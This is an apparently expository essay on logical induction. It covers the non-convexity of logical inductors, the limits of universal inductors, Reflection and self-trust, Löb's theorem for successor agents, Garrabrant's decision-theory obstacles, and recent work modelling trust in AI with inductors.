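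The restriction also makes forecasts easier to compute, since minimising a convex function is usually much easier than finding the fixed points that logical induction requires. *On the computational feasibility of forecasting using gamblers* suggests that the class probably includes the gamblers needed for "incomplete models". Kosoy (2017) uses this term in *Forecasting using incomplete models* for convex sets of probability distributions, which constrain the source of some data without fully describing it. But ordinary logical inductors must also withstand traders whose demand rises with the price, and these are the traders that detect a miscalibrated average.

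### Averages of limits

In the averaged market, the price of every sentence still converges, to the average of its limits in P and P′. Each liar sentence ends up with a price of 0 or 1 in both inductors, and so in the average. The counterexample depends on the price of φ_n on day n, before the deductive process has settled φ_n. It leaves open whether the average of two limits is itself the limit of some other logical inductor.

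In a comment on *The Set of Logical Inductors Is Not Convex*, Eisenstat asked whether the set of limits is convex. Eisenstat was also curious about "expanded limits", which record, for each efficiently listed sequence of sentences, the lowest level to which the day-n price of the nth sentence keeps returning. Expanded limits would retain some of the timing information that ordinary limits lose.

A reply that came out of a conversation with Garrabrant and Michael Dennis uses a counting argument to settle the question for ordinary limits. Every logical inductor is computable, and there are only countably many computer programs, so there are only countably many limits. If the limits of two inductors assign different probabilities to some sentence, say 0.3 and 0.8, then each real number λ between 0 and 1 gives a different mixture of the two limits, so there are uncountably many mixtures. Most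 of these mixtures cannot be limits of logical inductors, so the set of limits is not convex.

This doesn't settle the case of any particular mixture, such as the one with λ = 1/2. Counting can't exclude rational or computable weights, because there are only countably many of them. According to the reply, the interesting question is whether every mixture of limits with such weights belongs to a logical inductor. "Belongs to" must mean that some inductor converges to the mixture, since a limit is never itself a logical inductor. Such a mixture passes the obvious tests: it is a probability distribution over the complete, consistent extensions of PA, a program can approximate it, and it gives every undecided sentence a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

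### How close the limits come to other distributions

Further results about limits use *universal inductors*, which Garrabrant introduced in a separate post. A universal inductor is a sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of zeros and ones that is a logical inductor over an empty deductive process, so it never learns any of the bits. To get an inductor over PA, one matches bits to sentences, conditions on the bits for proved theorems being 1, and uses the probabilities of the other bits as the probabilities of their sentences. Conditioning on the theorems of set theory instead gives an inductor over set theory.

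Garrabrant's post didn't include a construction, but *What are universal inductors again* later gave one. Each day, the traders consider only finitely many bits. If the last of these is bit k, the construction uses a fixed-point argument to find probabilities for the 2^k strings of length k at which the traders can't profit, and treats every later bit as a fair coin flip.

A post that MIRI listed in its November newsletter proves that the limits of universal inductors are *dense* in one sense but not in another. They are dense in the topology of weak convergence, which means that for any probability distribution over infinite bit strings, any finite list of statements about finitely many bits, and any margin of error, some universal inductor has a limit that agrees with the distribution on every listed statement to within that margin.

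The proof adds one more trader to the usual construction, with a far larger budget than the others. If the target for some statement is 0.8, this trader buys shares when the price is below 0.8 and sells when it is above. If the price tended to 0.7, the trader would buy about a tenth of a share every day and gain without limit in every case where the statement is true. The algorithm that sets the prices caps the traders' combined gains in every case, so the price must tend to 0.8.

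The same method works for inductors over PA, so one can build an inductor whose price for Con(PA) tends to any rational number strictly between 0 and 1. As far as the post's author knew, this was the first construction of a logical inductor with a known limiting probability for a particular undecided sentence. By the counting argument, most mixtures of two inductors' limits are not themselves limits of inductors, but on any finite list of sentences, some inductor's limit is arbitrarily close to the mixture.

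This is no longer true if the approximation must hold for all events at once. (In technical terms, the limits are not dense in the topology of strong convergence.) Let W be an infinite string that no program can compute, even as the limit of a sequence of guesses, and take the distribution that gives W probability 1. Every universal inductor's limit gives probability 0 to the event that the whole string is exactly W. If one gave it a positive probability, then after some finite beginning of W, the rest of W would have a conditional probability above 1/2. Each further bit of W would then be the value with a conditional probability above 1/2. Since a program can approximate the inductor's limit, it could also find W as a limit of guesses, which contradicts the choice of W.

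Garrabrant also asked how far apart the limits P_∞ and P′_∞ of two universal inductors can be, and specifically whether each must *dominate* the other. One distribution dominates another if there is a constant ε > 0 such that, for every finite beginning σ of a string, the first assigns σ more than ε times the probability that the second does.

Both limits dominate the universal semimeasure, a standard benchmark for prediction based on the outputs of all computer programs, so neither can do much worse than any computable method of prediction. This doesn't determine how they compare with each other, because both could exceed the benchmark by factors that grow at different rates on different strings. A mixture λP_∞ + (1 − λ)P′_∞ always dominates both of its components, since it is at least λ times the first and at least 1 − λ times the second. If the answer to Garrabrant's question is yes, each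 component also dominates the mixture, so averaging two limits can improve on either one by at most a constant factor.

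## What do the posts show about reasoners that have beliefs about themselves?

Philosophers were arguing about trust in one's own later beliefs long before logical induction. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called *Reflection*. Let Cr_0(A) be your degree of belief in A now, and Cr_1(A) your degree of belief in A at some later time. Reflection requires

Cr_0(A | Cr_1(A) = r) = r.

You should believe A to degree r now, on the supposition that you will later believe it to degree r. If you think you are equally likely to end up believing A to degree 0.9 or 0.3, you should believe it to degree 0.6 now. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) describes people who obey this principle as treating their future selves as experts.

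Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a Dutch book. Suppose you think there is a 40% chance that you will later believe A to degree 0.8, but your current probability for A, given that you will, is only 0.5. A bookmaker buys a bet from you for 0.50. The bet pays 1 if A is true, and is void unless your later belief in A is 0.8. If your belief reaches 0.8, the bookmaker sells the same bet back to you for 0.80 and is 0.30 ahead whether or not A is true. A side bet on whether your belief will reach 0.8, at odds you consider fair, spreads this gain so that the bookmaker makes 0.12 in every case.

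The standard objection to Reflection is that you may have good reason to distrust your future self. In an example of David Christensen's, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Under Reflection, if you are certain that you will take LSQ, you should already be 99% confident that you will be able to fly. Other counterexamples involve forgetting. Someone who eats spaghetti one evening in ten may know, while eating it, that she will soon forget the meal and give it a probability of 10%, but she shouldn't doubt now what is on her plate. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of the critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that hearing the Sirens would impair his judgment.

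Briggs repairs the principle by restricting it to people who are certain they will update on true evidence by conditionalization, the standard rule. This doesn't cover a logical inductor, because the probability axioms Briggs uses give every necessary truth probability 1 from the start. The self-trust theorem (4.12.4) is a softened form of Reflection that follows instead from the absence of traders that exploit the inductor.

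Something like LSQ can still affect a logical inductor, because the criterion permits absurd prices on finitely many days, and the previous day's prices are not guaranteed to account for the coming error.

### Why a theory cannot vouch for its own proofs

In formal logic, the obvious way to express trust in one's own reasoning is "if I prove φ, then φ is true". Here □φ is the arithmetical sentence stating that PA proves φ. Löb's theorem, as stated in *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), is that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove this implication for every sentence, and in particular it can't prove it for "0 = 1".

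The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which also holds for PA with an extra axiom. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and add the negation of φ to PA as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that PA does not prove φ, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must then be inconsistent, which means that PA proves φ.

This causes trouble for an agent that acts only on what it can prove. Suppose it wants to replace itself with a faster successor that uses the same axioms and also acts only on proofs. It can't work through every proof the successor will find, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves to be safe is safe. Löb's theorem rules out that guarantee. The agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* explains that the axioms would then tend to get weaker with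 each replacement. An agent that began with a tower of ten theories, each able to prove the one below it sound, would reach the last theory after nine replacements.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied this problem under the name *Vingean reflection*, after the writer Vernor Vinge. A reasoner has to reason reliably about an agent that is better at thinking than it is, and whose individual thoughts it therefore can't predict. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* lists Vingean reflection and logical uncertainty among its four topics in the design of highly reliable agents.

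Löb's theorem can also help agents that reason about each other. Levine describes FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if and only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots play each other, let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". PA can verify that if a proof of φ exists, each program will find it and cooperate, so PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ, and the two programs cooperate. FairBot needs a complete proof, but Levine points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence before any proof is available, and that logical induction can supply that confidence.

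### What changes when probability replaces proof

During MIRI's question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum on 12 October 2016 (MIRI 2016), a reader asked how far logical induction had closed the gaps in our understanding of reasoners that reason about themselves. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of the paper, replied that a system which proved "if my future self proves A, then A is true" would be inconsistent. Benson-Tilsen added that the principle becomes feasible if one replaces "proves" with "assigns high probability to" and "true" with "probably true".

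The liar sentences show why this helps. The sentence behind Gödel's theorem is true exactly if PA does not prove it, and PA either proves a sentence or doesn't. A market can set prices between 0 and 1, and its prices for its own liar sentences settle there.

The theorem does not yet give the agent with a successor what it needs. It concerns an inductor's own later prices, so it would cover a successor that continues the same computation, but not a differently built one. The errors it allows vanish only in the long run, so it helps little if the first replacement is the one that matters. In the same thread, Soares, then MIRI's executive director, counted logical induction as serious progress on two, maybe three, of five big open problems, but also said that "it isn't that big a result" and is not in itself a tool for aligning AI systems.

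Garrabrant's open question is about trust in P_∞, which would add confidence in the beliefs an inductor's reasoning converges to. Trust in its beliefs on every computable later day doesn't supply this confidence. The inductor that resets its prices to 0 if PA turns out to be inconsistent trusts its beliefs on each of those days but doubts its limiting beliefs.

The difference matters most for sentences that the deductive process never settles. If the price of Con(PA) is 0.8, no later theorem will show whether that was a good price, and the closest thing to a final answer is the limit of the prices. With trust in P_∞, one could read today's price as an estimate of that limit. The limit still would not match the truth, since it is strictly between 0 and 1 even though Con(PA) is true.

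### When two reasoners disagree

*The Set of Logical Inductors Is Not Convex* gives a reason not to settle a disagreement between two reasoners by averaging their beliefs when they have the same information but unequal computing power. In Garrabrant's pair of markets, P′ can work out P's price for each liar sentence. An efficient trader can exploit the average of the two markets, but no efficient trader can exploit P′ alone. Garrabrant does not draw this inference about combining reasoners, and it covers only pairs like this one.

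P's prices for these sentences would follow those of P′ if those were available in time. This is a better reason to prefer P′ than the fact that no efficient trader can exploit it, which is also true of P. For every large n, PA proves "if the day-n price of φ_n in P′ is above 0.9, then φ_n is true", by tracing the computations. A program can list these statements efficiently, so by provability induction their prices in P approach 1. P assigns a probability of about 1/2 to P′ pricing φ_n above 0.9, and conditional on that, it assigns φ_n a probability near 1.

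The average does worse as an expert. By the same argument, conditional on the average being between 0.7 and 0.8, P gives φ_n a probability near 1, whereas Reflection would require a probability in that range. These results don't show what to do when each reasoner is stronger on a different subject, or when neither can compute the other's beliefs.

### Good beliefs and bad choices

An agent could use a logical inductor to predict the results of its actions and then choose the action with the best predicted result. In April 2017, Garrabrant described two obstacles to this plan.

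An agent that uses a logical inductor to make decisions never observes what would have followed from actions it didn't take. Suppose that on each day n it can take either $5 or $10, and its utility is the amount divided by 10. It takes the $5 if its expected utility conditional on taking the $5 is higher than its expected utility conditional on taking the $10, and otherwise takes the $10. Garrabrant shows that for some logical inductors this agent settles on the $5. In his example, one trader starts with most of the wealth and uses conditional bets to hold the expected utility at about 0.5 for taking the $5, which is correct, and about 0 for taking the $10, which should be 1. The agent never takes the $10, so the bets on it are void and the trader loses nothing. Self-trust doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't constrain beliefs conditional on events whose probability shrinks to zero.

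A commenter pointed out that this particular example can be fixed by keeping the inductor propositionally consistent and giving probability 1 to everything the deductive process has proved. But the example stands in for decisions where the agent can't prove what each action would lead to and has to learn from experience.

Another remedy is to make the agent explore, by taking any action whose probability falls below some small ε. It then takes the $10 on all but about a fraction ε of days. Exploration could be disastrous if one of the actions is very dangerous, and it also teaches the agent the wrong lesson when others predict its choices. Garrabrant's example is the utility function

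U_n = (A_n + 100 · P_n(A_n = 5)) / 1000,

where A_n is the amount taken. The agent gets a large bonus if its own inductor expects it to take the $5. With ε = 0.01, an agent that habitually takes the $5 gets about (5 + 99)/1000 = 0.104 a day, and one that habitually takes the $10 gets about (10 + 1)/1000 = 0.011. But on any given day the prediction is the same whichever action the agent takes, and the inductor can't foresee when it will explore. Experience therefore shows that taking the $10 always pays 0.005 more, and the agent converges to the habit that earns about a tenth as much.

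The other obstacle is information that an agent would do better to ignore. Each day a random bit b_n is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent knows the bit, but a much more powerful predictor does not. If the bit is 1, the agent receives up to 100 extra, in proportion to the predictor's probability that it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take the $10 when the bit is 1 and the $5 when it is 0. Before division by 1,000, this earns 110 and 5 respectively, an average of 57.5, while always taking the $10 earns 10. Yet the agent learns to take the $10 almost always, because when the bit is 0 there is no bonus to win, and when it is 1 the agent can no longer affect what it would have done otherwise. Garrabrant compares this to poker, where a player with a strong hand profits from how they would have played a weak one.

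*Updateless decision theory* handles such cases for an ordinary Bayesian agent by having it pick the policy that looks best under the probabilities it had before it learned anything. A logical inductor has no comparable prior, because its later prices don't come from conditioning its early prices on what it has learned since. Garrabrant had hoped that universal inductors would provide such a prior, but they don't work for this purpose.

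This second case also limits what self-trust can do for Vingean reflection. Before the agent learns the bit, it can fully trust the beliefs it will hold afterwards and still want to bind itself to a different choice from the one it would then make. So an agent that approves of its successor's beliefs may still have good reason to disapprove of the successor's decisions.

### Trust between inductors

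In 2026, Anson Berns and a collaborator began using logical inductors to study when people can justifiably trust AI. They use logical induction to model both human scientific and philosophical progress and AI systems as they improve. Their criterion of trust comes from the philosophy paper *Deference Done Better*. Roughly, you trust an expert if your estimate of any quantity, given that the expert's estimate of it is at least t, is also at least t. This criterion is weaker than Reflection and has the same form as the self-trust theorem.

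Berns has concentrated on negative results about particular proposals for making an AI trustworthy, and the collaborator on positive ones. They had Claude write the proofs and check them in Lean, a proof-checking language. Several times they found that the English description of a result differed greatly from the statement Lean had verified, and the collaborator is now reworking the results by hand before publishing them. The model also has both of Garrabrant's obstacles to good decisions, since it doesn't account for the benefits of being predictable and isn't updateless. It doesn't cover self-fulfilling prophecies either.

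Garrabrant's counterexample shows that an adviser can meet their criterion for trust on a subject while its stated probabilities are systematically too cautious. On the liar sentences, the average of P and P′ passes the test from P's point of view. Supposing that the average is at least 0.7, P gives φ_n a probability near 1, which is above 0.7. But an efficient trader can exploit that average.

A series of posts from the MATS research programme, also from 2026, uses an inductor's beliefs about itself to define agency. It treats actions as statements that come true when the predictor believes them. On this view, an agent's sense of choosing might be its uncertainty about what it will conclude. Awkwardly, this implies that an inductor loses its agency as its prices converge. The series also reinterprets the agent that always takes the $5 as having a strong preference for $5, which reordering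 the traders could change. A reviewer objected that this recognises only the preferences that behaviour reveals. The objection seems right for Garrabrant's example, where the agent's program includes a utility function and the agent gets less utility because of a false belief that it never tests.

Neither the announcement of the trust project nor the introduction to the MATS series takes up Garrabrant's question about P_∞ or the non-convexity result.
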